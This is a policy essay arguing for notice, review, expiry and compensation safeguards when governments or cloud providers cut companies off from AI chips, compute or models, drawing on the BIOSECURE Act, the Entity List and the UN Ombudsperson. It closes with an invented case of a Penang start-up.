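The BIOSECURE Act, which Congress passed in December 2025 as part of the annual defence authorisation act, requires officials to warn some companies before blacklisting them. It bars federal agencies from buying from "biotechnology companies of concern" and from hiring contractors that use those companies' products on federal work. Its procedure is a useful model for AI because it includes much of what sanctions lawyers had been requesting since 2006. But advance warning is riskier with chips, because an AI company can stockpile them while it waits for a decision, which a biotechnology company can't do with federal contracts.

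Nobody seems to have published a full set of safeguards for AI cut-offs. For sanctions, *Human Rights Standards for Targeted Sanctions* (Cortright and de Wet, 2010) collects three sets of minimum standards, from the law professor Bardo Fassbender in a study for the UN, from Kofi Annan as UN Secretary-General, and from the Eminent Jurists Panel, which the International Commission of Jurists set up to study counter-terrorism laws. All three include notice, a chance to be heard or correct errors, and impartial review. For compute, Heim and colleagues described measures short of a full cut-off. None of these sources specifies when to give notice about chips, cloud rental or model downloads, so any rule on timing, including every time limit suggested for AI, is an inference from the court cases and related laws.

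### A blacklist law that gives notice

The BIOSECURE procedure applies when the White House budget office itself finds that a company acts for a foreign adversary's government and poses a security risk. According to Ropes & Gray (2026), it works like this:

1. The budget office sends the company a notice with the criteria it relied on and, as far as security allows, the supporting information. The notice may also recommend steps that could get the designation lifted.
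2. The company has 90 days to contest the designation.
3. If the company does so, the budget office must send it a final determination before naming it publicly.
4. A company on the published list can ask to leave it, and the budget office must answer within 90 days.

The U.S. Senate's *BIOSECURE Act of 2025* (2025), a standalone bill with closely matching provisions, would also require the budget office to forward the company's arguments to two congressional committees within seven days, so an official who ignored a good argument might have to explain why.

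Keeping the name private until the final decision may help a company more than the 90 days do. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that after the Defense Department published WuXi AppTec's name in June 2026, one supplier suspended shipments in writing, and an online marketplace stopped customers from buying WuXi's services without a special exception. Law firms were advising clients to move to other suppliers. No BIOSECURE ban was in force against WuXi at the time. A private notice would have let the company correct the department's mistakes before its customers heard about them, although a publicly traded company may have to tell investors about such a notice.

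The procedure doesn't cover companies that reach the biotechnology list because they are already on the Defense Department's 1260H list. As Goodwin (2025) pointed out, no statute requires that department to warn a company or disclose its evidence while it deliberates. Since August 2026 the Hesai ruling has required notice under the Constitution, but only for companies with enough American connections to claim it. The budget office also has no deadline for its final determination, so a company could spend a year under a private accusation, though that would do much less harm than a year on a public list.

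The procedure is still untested. The first list is due on 18 December 2026, so a company needed its notice by 19 September to have the full 90 days to reply. The budget office can't properly include a company it notified later unless that company replied early.

### Criteria that a company can answer

Before it lists anyone, an authority should publish what conduct or technical capability justifies the penalty, and it should list parties only on those grounds. Annan argued that an adequate statement of the case requires clear criteria, and the Eminent Jurists Panel wanted the criteria to be public and non-discriminatory. The restriction to conduct or capability is an inference from listings such as NetForward's, where the only published ground was that the companies "pose a risk" of getting around export controls.

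For AI, a usable criterion might be "sold controlled chips to a listed party after its listing" or "runs more than 12 million units of processing performance for an embargoed country's military". A company accused under either criterion can respond with invoices or an inspection. One BIOSECURE criterion covers companies that gave genetic or similar biological data to an adversary's government, which someone can also prove or disprove. Another covers companies "affiliated with" an adversary's military, which is about as loose as the wording behind Tencent's one-sentence entry.

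BIS has argued since 2008, correctly, that nobody can describe in advance every act that might harm American interests, so a published list of criteria will sometimes miss a new trick. As soon as the authority discovers the gap, it can publish a new criterion and apply it to the company's later conduct. The first company to use the trick escapes punishment for what it did before then, but this seems acceptable for a measure whose stated purpose is to prevent harm.

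A legislature can still widen the criteria after losing in court, as Congress and the EU did. This safeguard only makes the change visible, so a company knows which of its activities now count against it.

### Proof, and a source for every fact

American law sets a low standard of evidence for blacklists. BIS needs "reasonable cause to believe" that a company is a threat, and a court reviewing the 1260H list asks whether a reasonable mind might accept the evidence as adequate. The Senate's BIOSECURE bill names no standard of proof for the budget office. For a lasting cut-off, the authority should have to find each ground more likely true than not and cite a source for every fact it relies on. This recommendation is an inference, though it fits the principle, which Cortright and de Wet found in British cases, that protection should match the seriousness of the consequences.

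The higher standard would let some real evaders escape. Suppose officials have files on 100 companies, each with a 40% chance of being right. Under a low standard they could list all 100, harming about 60 innocent companies, but under the higher standard they could list none, and about 40 evaders would carry on.

Officials can make more accurate decisions by letting the companies respond first. Suppose all 100 receive the accusations against them, 50 of the 60 innocent ones clear themselves with documents, and no evader manages to. Each of the remaining 50 accusations is then 80% likely to be right, well above the higher standard. That figure is optimistic because some evaders would forge documents, but it shows why notice helps the government as well as the company. While officials wait for replies, the weaker evidence could justify monitoring or a temporary cap on purchases.

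Citations alone won't prevent mistakes. The Defense Department's report on WuXi cited the web posts it misread, and the error went unnoticed because nobody with a reason to doubt it read them. An official who did not write the report should read each source before anyone signs the decision, and the company should receive the unclassified sources with the accusation. Checking a 23-page report like the one on WuXi would take perhaps a day.

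Officials should also finish their findings before they act. In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, the government wrote its memorandum only after issuing the public orders.

### Thirty days to reply

The authority should send the party its intended decision, the unclassified evidence and a summary of any secret evidence, then wait 30 days for a reply before it acts or publishes. The D.C. Circuit already requires most of this for the 1260H list, but it didn't specify a number of days. Section 4713, the procurement law the government used against Anthropic, sets a 30-day period. BIOSECURE gives 90 days, which suits companies whose contracts take years to move. For chips, 30 days seems a better compromise, since a company can find its invoices and share register in that time.

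Officials also need a test for what they may leave out of the summary. Under Section 3252, the other law used against Anthropic, the Secretary may limit disclosure only after finding in writing that disclosing the information would create a greater security risk than withholding it, according to the text on CustomsMobile. An authority could apply the same test to each fact instead of the whole file. Some facts should never be withheld. In the case of Jose Maria Sison, a Filipino communist leader living in the Netherlands, an EU court refused to let the authorities treat public court judgments against him as confidential.

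Notice and reply would take little staff time. BIS added at least 156 companies and institutions to the Entity List in 2025. If each notice and reply took 20 hours, the total would be 3,120 hours a year, less than the work of two full-time officials. Even at five times that, the cost would be small next to the $44 million that BIS received for extra enforcement and technology protection. What a warned target might do with the 30 days is a much more serious concern.

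### What a warned target could do

A company that learns it will soon lose access can stockpile chips, copy model weights, or move its business to a new, unlisted company. Any of these can defeat a restriction completely, and the government may never find out. A hearing held after the chips have shipped is of little use to the government. In May 2020 the Commerce Department restricted chips that foreign factories made for Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, but gave the factories 120 days to ship chips already in production. Huawei took delivery of as many as it could before the September deadline.

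The authority can prevent most stockpiling by capping purchases during the reply period. Suppose a company normally buys 500 chips a month. With 30 days' warning and no cap, it might order a year's supply of 6,000. If its suppliers may deliver only its recent monthly average, it gets 500. For a two-year restriction, the government gives up one month in 24, or about 4% of the effect. BIS could already impose such a cap through private letters to suppliers. The letters would miss honest distributors that BIS doesn't know about. Smugglers would ignore them, but they would also ignore the Entity List.

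Copying is harder to prevent. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. At ten gigabits a second, a customer could copy it in about 27 minutes, so even one day's notice would be too long if the measure is meant to keep the weights from that customer. This problem doesn't arise for users of a model such as Claude, who never receive the weights because the model runs on servers that the developer or its cloud partners control. They can still train a rival model on its answers, but that takes a great many questions, so a usage limit would slow them down.

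An owner warned of a listing can register a new company in a few days, but it can also do so the day after the listing, so notice mainly gives it a head start. The authority could remove that advantage by treating anything the target transfers to an associate after the date of the notice as if the target still held it. American bankruptcy law similarly lets a trustee recover some payments that a failing firm made in the 90 days before it filed. The rule on transfers would work well for contracts and cloud accounts, which officials can trace, but badly for chips that have already reached another country.

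These answers lead to a test. Notice defeats a measure if the target could finish, within the notice period, what the measure is supposed to prevent, and no temporary cap would stop it. The test gives different answers for different AI controls:

| Measure | What a warned target could do | Timing of notice |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a shipment in transit | Send it to another port or buyer | Stop it first, give reasons the same day, and decide within 30 days |
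| Blocking a one-off download of model weights | Finish the download | Block it first, then follow the same steps |
| Ending future chip sales | Bring orders forward | 30 days before, with deliveries capped at the recent average |
| Ending a continuing cloud rental | Rent more, or finish its current work | 30 days before, with usage capped |
| Closing an AI account | Use it more heavily | Before closure, with usage capped, unless someone is using it for an attack |
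| Excluding a supplier from government contracts | Hide its ownership | 30 days before |
| Renewing any of these measures | Very little that it could not do already | Always before |

Cloud rental is the easiest hardware case because the provider keeps the chips. A customer with 800 chips gets 576,000 chip-hours from a 30-day notice period, about 4% of what it would have used in two years. If the danger is a particular training run that would finish within the month, the provider can save its state and pause it. An innocent customer can then resume the work later. The delay may let a competitor release its model first, but it does less harm than ending the run.

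The last row follows the EU's rule for renewing an asset freeze, where surprise no longer matters because the money is already frozen. An AI company that has been on a list for a year has had that time to find other suppliers, so warning it about renewal adds almost no risk.

Some risk will remain, because the purchase cap won't reach every distributor and officials will sometimes misjudge what a target can do in a month. Whether that risk justifies acting without notice depends on the party. In Hesai's case, the D.C. Circuit rejected general fears about evasion and asked for evidence about Hesai. AI controls also need to distinguish general fears from evidence about a particular party.

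### An urgency exception that runs out

An authority should be able to skip the notice period only if it has written down what this party could do during that period, the evidence for that, and why a cap would not prevent it. The measure should then lapse after 30 days unless the authority has heard the party and confirmed the decision. The requirement for written reasons comes from the D.C. Circuit's demand for a "particularized" showing. The expiry date is an inference, and the closest proposal in the sanctions literature is the Eminent Jurists Panel's call for listings with strict time limits.

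American judges work under a similar rule. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but only on specific sworn facts about immediate harm, and the order expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it. The exception to advance hearings also covers more than movable goods. Besides the yacht seizure, the judges in Hesai's case mentioned a 1988 ruling that let the government close a foreign mission without an advance hearing, because international relations can change suddenly.

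Anthropic waited until June for an answer about an exclusion that began in March. If the exclusion had expired after 30 days, the Defense Department would have had to answer in April or let Claude back in.

Officials should not get the exception when their own phase-out lasts longer than the reply period, as the 180-day phase-out of Claude did. If they need to stop new installations at once, an order limited to those would be enough.

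The main objection is that a missed deadline could lift restrictions on a dangerous party. One 30-day extension, signed by a more senior official with a written explanation, would give the authority time to finish a file that is nearly ready. The authority will sometimes need longer than 60 days, for example when a foreign intelligence service is slow to approve a summary, and it will then have to lift the measure or rely on other evidence. That is a real loss, but without a fixed date a temporary measure can last as long as the officials who imposed it want.

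### Milder measures first

Before it cuts a party off, an authority should explain in writing why a usage cap, monitoring or a licence condition would not be enough. It should also respond to any milder measure the party proposes in its reply. Heim and colleagues described several such options for cloud providers, which could slow a customer's access, restrict one type of work until the customer has the right approval, or turn off a single workload. They compared this to a bank that holds one suspicious payment for review while the account stays open.

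The law on supply chain risks already contains the first part of this rule. According to the U.S. Code, section 4713 requires the agency to summarise the less intrusive measures it considered and explain why they were not reasonably available. But the D.C. Circuit's Anthropic ruling made this test easy to meet. Having officials answer the party's own proposals would help, because the party would find the alternatives and the agency would need to consider perhaps three or four instead of every possible one.

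Compute caps suit some dangers much better than others. Cutting a customer from 1,000 chips to 100 makes a training run take about ten times as long, so a cap is effective against anyone who needs a lot of compute soon. It does almost nothing against a criminal writing phishing emails, which takes very little compute. A provider might instead block such requests or close that one user's access, as OpenAI can when a developer sends it an identifier for each end user.

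A licence condition also gives the party something it can do about its situation. Latham & Watkins describe the steps in a BIOSECURE notice as one way a company might shed its designation, but Ropes & Gray note that the budget office can still refuse after the company has taken them. A stronger rule for AI, again an inference, would require an authority that names a step to lift the measure once the party completes it, unless the authority has a new ground and gives notice of it. Officials might respond by naming fewer steps, which would be worse for everyone, so the rule should let them withdraw a step if they discover that the party lied.

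### A finding for each associate

The BIOSECURE Act treats a listed company's affiliates better than BIS's suspended Affiliates Rule did. Under the Act, a subsidiary, parent or successor counts as a company of concern only if it is subject to a foreign adversary's control, works in biotechnology and poses a security risk. Under the Affiliates Rule, 50% ownership by a listed company was enough by itself.

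For AI controls, a penalty should extend to an associate of a listed party only after a separate finding that the associate meets the published criteria or that the listed party controls it. An associate whose only problem is its ownership should have 90 days to change its ownership. This opportunity is an inference from the Rusal settlement, in which Oleg Deripaska reduced his stake, and from the 60 days that BIS allowed some joint ventures.

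BIS's best argument against individual findings is that a listed firm can register new companies faster than officials can examine them. The answer is to treat old and new companies differently. If the listed party set up or bought a company after the date of its own notice, officials need to prove only the date and the ownership, and the penalty can apply at once. A translation start-up that has served its own customers for six years should get an individual finding first, because a listed company can't create a business like that overnight.

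Founders often can't make a shareholder sell. An investor who holds 50% may refuse, or may demand a ruinous price because he knows the company needs his signature. The cure should therefore also allow the company to let him keep his shares but suspend his votes, board seats, dividends and access to technical information.

The main danger is a fake sale to a friend. To detect one, officials would have to find out who the buyer was and where the money came from, which takes time and sometimes fails. During the 90 days, the associate could keep buying chips at its recent average rate, so the government would lose about three times as much as it does from giving notice to the listed company. If officials think that loss is too great for a particular associate, they can use the urgency exception and explain why.

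### Time to move out

Anyone who must leave a service, and the customers who depend on them, should have enough time to switch and be able to take their own data with them. The most generous example is BIOSECURE's five years, during which an agency can keep hiring contractors that use a listed company's services under contracts made before the ban takes effect. In its *BIOSECURE Act Update* (2026), Greenberg Traurig expects the bans to start in about August or September 2028 and the protection for old contracts to run until about June 2033. The firm thinks that companies already on the 1260H list in December 2025 get none of this protection. Ropes & Gray read the Act as giving it to every listed company, and the Senate bill's text supports that reading.

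Drug makers need the time because moving production of a biological drug takes 12 to 24 months. AI customers can switch faster, so their periods could be much shorter. Thirty days would be enough for most firms to move from one model to another, and cloud customers could get the 90 days' notice that British banks must now give. These periods are estimates based on how long an ordinary customer needs, and a regulator could improve them by asking customers.

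A wind-down period protects customers more than the listed party. WuXi's customers began leaving within weeks, years before any BIOSECURE ban could apply to them. An industry expert for WuXi explained that anyone who expects a relationship to end "has every rational incentive to begin that transition now". Even with a wind-down period, therefore, a party needs a chance to reply before it is publicly listed.

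Security officials can fairly object that a long run-off leaves a supposed threat in place, but the run-off can exclude new business and customers who are committing crimes. A customer should get back its own documents, code and conversation histories unless they are evidence of a crime or contain controlled technology. If a provider suspects that the files include model weights the customer is not allowed to have, it should keep the files, without reading or deleting them, until someone decides whether to return them. Storage costs little, and a customer who wins can then recover its work.

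### Protection for careful providers

Fair rules for governments won't help much if cloud providers refuse doubtful customers before any official is involved. Under the export regulations, a provider can face a large penalty for serving a prohibited customer but none for refusing a legitimate one. The same incentive led banks to drop whole groups of customers. A provider that follows a published checking procedure should not be penalized if an evader gets past it, unless the provider knew about the evasion. The procedure would include asking the customer for missing documents, reading the reply, and recording the reason for any refusal.

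No named author seems to have proposed this for compute, but the BIOSECURE Act is a partial precedent. An earlier version would have barred agencies from hiring a contractor that knew, or had reason to believe, that its contracts would require a listed company's products. The final version applies only if the contractor knows. Ropes & Gray notes that this change reduces the checking the government must do before contracting with a firm.

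Protecting providers from penalties once they have reviewed a customer would let more customers keep their service. At the invented provider with 1,098 flagged customers, about 9% are evaders, serving one costs $300,000 in penalties, and a review costs $500. If the review misses one evader in ten, just under 1% of the customers who pass are evaders, so each customer who passes carries an expected penalty of about $2,900. Reviewing a customer then pays only if the customer brings in more than about $3,500 in profit. With the protection, that figure falls to about $550, so customers who bring in between the two amounts keep their service if they pass the review.

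Providers that are protected for following the procedure will have less reason to look beyond it. One might collect the documents, ignore an obvious forgery and claim protection. The protection should therefore end when a provider disregards a specific warning sign that it recorded, and BIS should inspect a sample of files each year. A provider that refuses flagged customers without asking them anything should also lose the protection for those it accepts, which would give it a financial reason to ask.

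Customers worth less than $550 would still lose out. A shared service could check a small company once and let it show the result to every provider, which would spread the $500 over several accounts. A mistake would also reach every provider, so the service would need to let the company see and correct its record.

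## How should a cut-off party be able to challenge the decision?

The US government already runs a correction service for people it confuses with someone on a blacklist. A traveller whom airport officers repeatedly stop can write to the Department of Homeland Security's Traveler Redress Inquiry Program (DHS TRIP), which checks whether the terrorist watchlist is the cause. About 26,000 people a year do so, according to a Federal Register notice (2025).

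A company that loses its compute has nothing similar. It would also need more than a correction service, because officials may identify the right company but rely on wrong facts, or on facts they won't disclose. The cheapest remedies should come first, so that only the hard disputes reach a judge. Congress would have to write most of these remedies into export control law, since a foreign company without ties to the United States generally can't rely on the Constitution. The time limits suggested for each remedy are estimates, because no AI rule sets any.

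### A desk for mistaken identity

When a traveller only resembles someone on the watchlist, the Transportation Security Administration, which screens airline passengers, puts the traveller on a Cleared List. The traveller gets a seven-digit number to enter when buying tickets.

The Government Accountability Office's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025) examined about 20,000 requests that US citizens and residents sent over almost 22 months. Only 289 came from people who were on the watchlist or whom officers had confused with someone on it. The government kept 171 of these people on the list unchanged, removed 88 and moved nine to a less severe category. The other 21 had never been on it. Mistaken identity therefore accounted for 21 of the 118 requests that exposed a problem, or about 18%. Some of the 88 may have belonged on the list when officials first added them, but a service that checked only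 identity would have helped none of them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could run a desk that decides within two working days whether a customer is the listed party. The customer would send a registration number and a share register. If the customer isn't the listed party, BIS would send the clearance to every provider, so the customer wouldn't have to remember a clearance number. Even 26,000 requests a year, at an hour each, would need only about 15 officials. A forger might fool the desk, but would gain only a statement that it isn't one listed company, and the provider's other checks would still apply.

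Courts are slow to fix this kind of error. In 2004 an FBI agent ticked the wrong boxes on a form and put Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford, on the No Fly List. Police detained her at San Francisco airport in January 2005. Nine years later, in January 2014, a federal judge found that the listing was a mistake and ordered the government to correct its records. Her lawyers valued their work at more than $3 million.

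### A reason and a human at the provider

A provider that refuses or closes an account should tell the customer which of a few published grounds it relied on, and name the shareholder, document or event behind it. A workable list of reason codes would be:

1. the customer's name or documents match those of a listed party;
2. a particular owner is the problem;
3. the customer or its parent has its headquarters in a restricted place;
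4. a document is missing;
5. the customer's use of the service looked suspicious;
6. the government ordered the refusal;
7. the provider has its own commercial reason.

A customer given the sixth code would know to take its complaint to the agency. Without that code, the provider and the agency could each say that the other made the decision.

American lenders have had a similar duty since the 1970s. They must give rejected applicants specific reasons or tell them how to get those reasons. Regulators publish a sample form with reasons to tick, such as too little income, and don't accept "internal standards" as an explanation. The EU's Digital Services Act also requires some online services to explain their restrictions.

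The customer should then have five working days to ask for a review by someone who took no part in the refusal, and the provider should have another five to complete it. If all 1,098 flagged customers of the hypothetical provider asked for a review, the reviews would cost $549,000 at $500 each, or about $5.50 for each of its 100,000 customers.

Providers would be tempted to tick the seventh code every time because it needs no proof. BIS could sample their files and end the proposed protection from penalties for any provider that did this. A precise code also helps evaders, because if the provider names a shareholder, an evader could put a friend in that shareholder's place. A provider that has reported a suspected crime should therefore be able to withhold the details, as long as it says that it is withholding them.

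### When the agency doesn't answer

A deadline does little if nothing happens when an agency misses it. The Supreme Court held in *Brock v. Pierce County* (1986) that an agency doesn't lose its power to act merely because it is late, unless Congress has specified a consequence. The End-User Review Committee's 30-day limit for voting on Entity List removals has no such consequence. Moloney cites the criminal case against Huawei, in which a federal judge found in 2024 that the government's "varied and lengthy response times" showed the need for a set deadline. The government had to meet that deadline or agree an extension with the defendants.

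DHS TRIP has the same weakness. In March 2025, GAO made 24 recommendations to the agencies involved, several of them about setting time limits for answering complaints or checking whether staff met those limits. By August, the agencies had carried out one of the 24.

BIS should have 30 days from the date it receives a removal request to decide it. After that, the company could treat silence as a refusal and go to an independent reviewer. The Federal Tort Claims Act, under which people sue the government for injuries, has a similar rule with a six-month limit. Treating silence as approval would put more pressure on BIS, but a dangerous company could then get off the list because an official was ill and missed the deadline.

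The agency might respond by sending everyone a one-line refusal on the 29th day, so the reviewer should accept any factual claim the agency has not answered, unless something in the file contradicts it.

### A reviewer who can read the secret file

When the UN Ombudsperson recommends removing a name from the sanctions list, the recommendation takes effect unless all fifteen members of the sanctions committee reject it. Biersteker and van den Herik found that the committee has never done so. A similar reviewer for AI restrictions would see everything the agency saw, hear from the company, and report within 60 days. A recommendation to lift the restriction would take effect 30 days later unless the head of the department overruled it in writing.

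One official can overrule a reviewer's recommendation much more easily than the UN committee can, because all fifteen governments on the committee have to agree. The written decision should therefore answer the reviewer's findings one by one and go to the company and to Congress, with any secret part in an annex. The head of the department should have to sign it personally.

UN rules have let the Ombudsperson shorten the information-gathering stage when the states that proposed a name don't object to its removal. In *Letter dated 27 September 2024 from the Ombudsperson*, Malanjum (2024) reported that he could not do so that summer because a proposing state objected. In an American version, the reviewer could finish in two weeks if no department opposed removal.

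The reviewer should also say whether the original decision was wrong, since that would determine whether the company gets compensation. The Ombudsperson doesn't consider this question. If the company stays on the list, the agency should revise its published reasons to match the reviewer's findings. Malanjum has asked the UN committee to do this for people it keeps on the list, because some will petition again and need to know the current case against them.

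### Which kind of reviewer?

A specialist tribunal is an alternative to an ombudsperson. Britain has one, the Proscribed Organisations Appeal Commission, for groups that it bans as terrorist. In June 2006 supporters of the PMOI, an Iranian opposition group, asked the government to unban it, and the government refused. The commission read the open and secret evidence and in November 2007 called the refusal "perverse". The ban ended in June 2008. A third option is to leave challenges to the ordinary courts, with special advocates in closed hearings, as in Bank Mellat's case.

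| | Ombudsperson | Specialist tribunal | Special advocates in ordinary courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | UN Ombudsperson | UK commission, in the PMOI's case | UK courts, in Bank Mellat's case |
| Time taken | 13 to 14 months for two petitions decided in 2024 | Two years from first request to removal | Three years and eight months from order to final judgment |
| Caseload | 111 petitions by September 2024 | A few appeals since 2001 | No separate caseload |
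| Secrecy | Governments choose what to share; the petitioner gets a redacted report | The tribunal and the advocate see the file | The judge and the advocate see the file |
| Independence | Can recommend but not order | Can order | Can order, and judges are hard to remove |
| Cost | A small permanent office | Judges and a registry, even in quiet years | Little between cases, a lot for each one |

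These are single cases, and the two British ones include appeals, so the times are only a rough guide. An ombudsperson still looks quickest, partly because one person can ask questions without scheduling a hearing. But someone else can overrule the ombudsperson's conclusion.

A tribunal makes most sense if many companies appeal. The special court that Congress created in 1996 to deport suspected terrorists on secret evidence heard no cases in its first 25 years. A more useful American precedent is the Data Protection Review Court, which President Biden set up by executive order in October 2022 for Europeans who complain about US surveillance. Its members come from outside the government, read secret files and appoint a special advocate for each complainant. But the complainant receives a standard reply that doesn't reveal whether any surveillance took place, and such a reply would not help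 a company trying to correct an accusation.

The best choice seems to be an ombudsperson first, and then an ordinary court with a special advocate for companies that lose before the ombudsperson. If half of the 156 names that BIS added to the Entity List in 2025 went to the ombudsperson and each case took 150 hours, the office would need about seven lawyers. At $250,000 each, including overheads, they would cost about $1.75 million a year, which is less than Ibrahim's lawyers asked for in one case.

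### A court that can see everything

Congress should end the export law's exemption from ordinary judicial review for decisions that name a party but keep it for general rules about goods and countries. A judge would receive the agency's whole file, including the secret part, and decide whether the evidence supports the published reasons. The D.C. Circuit already reviews exclusions from government contracts under section 4713, so judges are used to security files of this kind.

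Judges can decide many of these disputes without understanding threats, although the agencies' main argument against court review is that judges lack that understanding. The judge in WuXi AppTec's case only had to compare a government report with its sources. Where a dispute depends on a prediction about a foreign army, judges will probably defer to the agency, and the company will probably lose.

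Winning a challenge also has to change the party's situation. The D.C. Circuit left Hesai on the list without setting a deadline for a new decision. Under a better rule, an unlawful listing would end 60 days after the judgment unless the agency had made a new decision using the correct procedure. An agency with good evidence could meet that deadline, especially since it would already have assembled its file for the court.

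### Expiry and the way off

An Entity List entry lasts until somebody removes it. Biersteker and van den Herik compare six arrangements for challenging UN listings, from no procedure in 2000 to court review, and find that none includes regular review of the names. An AI restriction should end after two years unless the agency renews it on new evidence, meaning something the party has done since the last decision or a specific reason to think it would resume its earlier conduct.

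Expiry would change who has to win the vote. Suppose again that each of the committee's four permanent departments has an 80% chance of judging a company correctly, independently of the others:

| Rule | A mistaken listing stays | A genuine threat comes off |
|---|---|---|
| Removal needs all four votes, as now | 59% | Under 1% |
| Renewal needs three of four votes | 3% | 18% |
| Renewal needs two of four votes | 18% | 3% |

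The middle rule protects companies best but releases almost a fifth of the real threats. Renewal with two votes looks like a better compromise, and the independent reviewer could catch more of the mistakes. For a hypothetical list of 3,000 names, a ten-hour review of each every two years would take about nine officials.

Officials might renew every restriction automatically, as the EU has often done with its sanctions. Requiring fresh evidence would make that harder, but a court or reviewer would have to enforce the requirement.

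A company also needs to know how to get off the list sooner, especially if it did nothing wrong and has no reforms to offer the committee. BIS should publish three separate routes: disproving the facts, showing that the conduct has stopped, or removing the owner who caused the problem. It should also say what documents each route requires. The BIOSECURE Act's removal petition is a partial model.

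Published criteria for removal would reduce the government's bargaining power in trade talks to some extent, and the Security Council fears a similar effect on its peace talks. Officials could still remove a company early as part of a deal, but they could not keep it on the list for leverage once it had met the criteria.

Biersteker and van den Herik point out that private firms may keep counting a listing against someone after it is removed. If the reviewer finds that the listing was a mistake, the removal notice should say so, and BIS should tell providers not to treat the old entry as a warning sign.

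### Paying for mistakes

The Equal Access to Justice Act of 1980 lets some parties recover legal fees after beating the federal government, unless the government's position was "substantially justified". It excludes companies with more than 500 employees or a net worth above $7 million, and it caps hourly rates. In Ibrahim's case, the judge first awarded about $450,000 of the more than $3 million her lawyers requested, and in 2019 an appeals court told him to reconsider the amount.

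A company that gets off the list because the facts were wrong should recover reasonable fees whatever its size, including fees for the ombudsperson stage. Compensation for lost business should go only to companies whose listing rested on an error that officials could have found by reading their own sources or the company's reply, and it should be capped at perhaps $1 million per case. Ten such awards a year would total at most $10 million, under a quarter of the extra $44 million that BIS received for enforcement and technology protection.

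The cap would leave a large company to bear most of its losses, but without one, officials might be too afraid of a billion-dollar claim to act against a real threat. They might also refuse to admit errors, so the ombudsperson, not the agency, should decide whether an error was avoidable.

### A start-up in Penang

In an invented case, a 22-person start-up in Penang, Malaysia, builds speech recognition for Malay and Tamil on 64 rented chips. A Singapore fund whose name resembles that of a blacklisted company owns 12% of the start-up.

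| Day | What happens | Access to chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The provider's software flags the fund. The provider sends the ownership code and the fund's name | Capped at recent use |
| 2 | The start-up sends the fund's registration number to the correction desk and asks the provider for a review | Capped |
| 4 | The desk confirms that the fund is not the listed company | Capped |
| 8 | The provider's reviewer clears the name, but learns that a different listed company, a chipmaker, owns 40% of the fund. She keeps the account open and tells BIS | Capped |
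| 20 | BIS announces to the start-up that it intends to bar providers from serving it. Its summary alleges that the start-up gave its model weights to the chipmaker in March | Capped |
| 45 | The start-up replies with download logs and an agreement showing that the fund has no board seat | Capped |
| 50 | BIS issues the order, with a 90-day wind-down | Capped |
| 55 | The start-up offers to suspend the fund's votes and its right to information, and asks BIS to lift the order | Capped |
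| 85 | BIS has not replied. The start-up treats this as a refusal and goes to the ombudsperson | Capped |
| 140 | The wind-down ends | None |
| 145 | The ombudsperson finds that the secret report is about another company in the fund's portfolio and recommends lifting the order | None |
| 175 | The Secretary of Commerce has not overruled the recommendation, so the order ends | Restored |

If the name match had been the only problem, the case would have ended on day 8. Under today's rules, the provider could have closed the account on day 1 without saying why.

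The start-up still loses its chips for 35 days. If its fixed costs are $8,000 a day, it loses $280,000. It could claim this and its legal fees because BIS had the download logs and had misread its own report. Most of the loss came from waiting for BIS to answer the offer. If the start-up had gone to the ombudsperson on day 51, the order would have ended around day 141. The law should let a party negotiate with the agency and apply to the ombudsperson at the same time.

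If the Secretary had overruled the recommendation, the start-up could have gone to court, but only if Congress had given foreign companies that right. The order would in any case have expired two years after day 50. A start-up that had passed on its weights would also have won through the same process if it had forged the logs well enough to convince the ombudsperson.

### Would it work?

Intelligence agencies would worry that allies will stop sharing secrets if an outsider can read them. But governments do show classified material to the UN Ombudsperson, under standing arrangements that can settle in advance how he may use it in his reports. Malanjum wants governments to sign these arrangements before a case begins, because the deadlines leave little time to negotiate. An American ombudsperson could make similar arrangements with allies and let them decide what the company sees. If an ally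 refused to show the material even to the ombudsperson, BIS would have to do without it, and some justified restrictions would fail.

Fears that an ombudsperson would receive too many appeals are probably exaggerated. The UN office received no new petitions between late March and late September 2024. AI companies have more money for lawyers than most people on the UN list, though a lawyer helped in 64 of the first 111 UN cases. If all 156 of the names BIS added in 2025 had appealed, the ombudsperson's office would have needed 14 lawyers instead of seven. DHS TRIP does receive a large number of requests, but most end at the least expensive stage. Of roughly 20,000 requests that GAO examined, only nine led to the fuller procedure that tells people why they are on the No Fly List.

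According to the Senate Homeland Security Committee's *Mislabeled as a Threat*, the government now tells US citizens and residents whether they are on the No Fly List because a court found the earlier process unconstitutional. Several courts have upheld the new process. But the final appeal is not independent, because it goes to the head of the TSA, which enforces the list. GAO counted one such appeal, which failed. Eight of the nine requests for reasons were still open when its study period ended.

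An outside ombudsperson can also come under pressure. The UN post exists only until June 2027 unless the Security Council extends it, according to Security Council Report's *S/RES/2734*, so its holder depends on the governments whose listings he reviews. A single seven-year term and a separate budget would help, but they might not be enough in the United States, where President Trump removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in January 2025 and left it without a quorum. The court stage matters partly because a President can't remove judges.

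A listed company would gain little by delaying its appeal, because the restriction stays in force during the review once any wind-down has ended. But a foreign government could try to swamp the ombudsperson with appeals from hundreds of shell companies, so the office should be able to join cases with the same owner and reject repeat requests that contain nothing new. A competitor of the Penang start-up might also send BIS a false tip, or keep submitting "new evidence" to prolong the review. Competitors should be able to send information once, and the start-up should see at least a summary of it, but competitors should have no right to extend a deadline.

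### What agencies should publish

Nobody can tell whether such a system works without figures that most agencies don't publish. GAO could study DHS TRIP only from December 2021, because before then the programme had not tracked all the data GAO needed. BIS should publish these every year, with separate figures for small companies and for each type of restriction:

- how many customers providers refused under each reason code, and how many of them asked for a review;
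- the median time for each stage, and the time within which it finished nine cases in ten;
- how many requests ended in silence;
- how many restrictions ended because the facts were wrong, because the party changed, or because the agency broke the procedure;
- how often the ombudsperson recommended removal, and how often the department overruled the recommendation;
- how often officials acted without notice, and how many of those measures they later confirmed;
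- how many parties got their access back and then diverted chips or helped a listed company.

The last figure is essential because an agency could make all the others look good by clearing everyone. That figure would still leave out evaders whom nobody caught.

Successful appeals don't reveal the error rate either, so the ombudsperson should also investigate a random sample of refusals that nobody challenged. If 20 out of 200 were wrong, the error rate for all such refusals would probably be between about 6% and 14%. At 150 hours each, 200 full investigations would occupy about 18 lawyers for a year, more than the rest of the office. Spending ten hours on each, enough to compare the stated reason with the documents, would occupy little more than one.
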